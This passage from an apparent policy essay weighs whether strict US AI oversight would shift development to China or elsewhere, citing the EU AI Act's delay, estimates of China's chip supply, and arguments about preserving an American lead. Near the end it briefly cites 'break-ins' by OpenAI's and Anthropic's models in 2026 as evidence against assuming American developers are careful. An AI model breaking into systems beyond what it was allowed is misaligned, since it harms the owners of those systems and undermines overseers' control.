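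Fear that AI development will move elsewhere has affected European law more than any actual move has. The EU hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, as many had copied its privacy law. Tran (2025) argues in an opinion article, *The Age of AI Anxiety*, that lobbying by technology companies, resistance from member states and American trade pressure turned the Act into "a diluted compromise". The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

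The European Commission wanted the delay partly to help European companies compete and partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Enforcing the duties without those standards might have produced more confusion than safety. The delay has little effect on catastrophic risk because it did not cover the duties for the most capable general-purpose models. But if a carelessly built hiring system harms applicants during those 16 months, fear of losing business to other countries will be partly to blame, even if no company would have moved.

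The following table separates displacement that happened from displacement that people predicted.

| Claim | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California | Newsom vetoed it, and the companies grew under a milder law | Argument, never tested |
| OpenAI paused talks about more office space | One anonymous source; its hardware venture leased more in 2026 | A temporary pause, if true |
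| OpenAI might leave over its restructuring | It denied this and stayed | Reported threat |
| Regulation keeps AI products out of Europe | Several arrived months late | Occurred, mostly because of privacy and competition law |
| Strict rules make Europe uncompetitive in AI | The EU postponed its high-risk duties | Argument that helped to change the law |

### How much could move to China

American politicians who warn that strict oversight will push AI development abroad usually have China in mind. It is more realistic to worry that Chinese developers would win customers or take the technical lead than that American companies would move their laboratories to China, because US export controls restrict the chips they would need there.

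China's shortage of computing power limits how much AI development Chinese developers could take on. For the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimated each building's power supply from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

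Comparing two sites could mislead if China had many more of them, but its total supply of chips is also small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A longer Epoch AI report estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory, a scarce component, as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei also has little to spare for new customers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply.

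For a rough estimate from these figures, suppose Chinese developers could take on extra work equal to all of Huawei's output, or 4% of Nvidia's, and American rules cut risk at home by 30%. Under the break-even formula, each unit of work in China would have to be more than eight times as dangerous as unregulated American work to cancel the benefit. China also has imported Nvidia chips and other domestic chipmakers, so the extra work could be greater. At 12% of Nvidia's output, the Chinese work would still have to be more than three times as dangerous.

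Computing power is an imperfect measure of what could move. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so an American business could switch to one and run it on American computers. A few advanced models might also matter more than their share of the world's chips suggests. And development could move to countries other than China, such as the United Arab Emirates, which has bought Nvidia's chips with American permission.

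American chip export policy may affect China's AI capacity far more than American safety rules do. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if three million of Nvidia's H200 chips went to China in 2026, the country would gain an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not before 2029. A government that wants strict audits but fears Chinese competition could keep the audits and restrict chip exports.

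Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in chips would suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, published in spring 2025, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American capabilities that year, although the US would keep its advantage in computing power. Chinese models still trail by some months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best ones had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

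The danger of China catching up depends partly on its rules. China already requires companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the authorities, though much of that process concerns political content. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The plan is not yet binding, and outsiders would find it hard to check how Chinese officials enforced any rules that came from it. But if the rules turned out to be serious, *m* could be close to 1, and displacing development to China would add little to total risk.

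### Would a slowdown hand over the lead?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose slowing down American developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US needs a comfortable lead over China so that it can use some of that lead to work on safety. A developer two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, while one only two months ahead would feel it had to continue. On this view, a rule that uses up the lead on early models that aren't very dangerous leaves no time for caution when models become more dangerous.

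This argument has some force. If the American lead were seven months and Chinese developers kept their pace, three waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed could use up most or all of the lead. A single wait would leave more than half of it.

But if American developers slow down, Chinese developers might slow down too, at least in part, because they learn from American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Chinese developers could also catch up suddenly by stealing American models' weights, so a rule that forced American companies to protect their weights could preserve the American lead even if it delayed a release.

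A lead also makes people safer only if someone is willing to slow down. If OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic, a seven-month lead over China does not make Anthropic's managers more likely to wait. A rule that binds both companies could let them use the lead for testing.

The argument also assumes that foreign developers are more careless than American ones. Some may be, but the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are a reason to ask for evidence. If unregulated American work is nearly as dangerous as Chinese work, *m* is only slightly above 1, and strict oversight would make the world safer even if it moved considerable development abroad.

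An agreement between the two governments would remove much of their worry. Neither would want to lose control of its own AI, but each would need to verify that the other was complying. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres, which are hard to hide, as the satellite images of Horinger suggest. Better training methods, which let a developer do more with the same chips, would be harder to detect. Until such an agreement exists, American lawmakers could make any delay end automatically if Chinese models come within, say, three months of the American frontier. That would limit how much of its lead the country could lose, but it would also remove the restraint when the race was closest.
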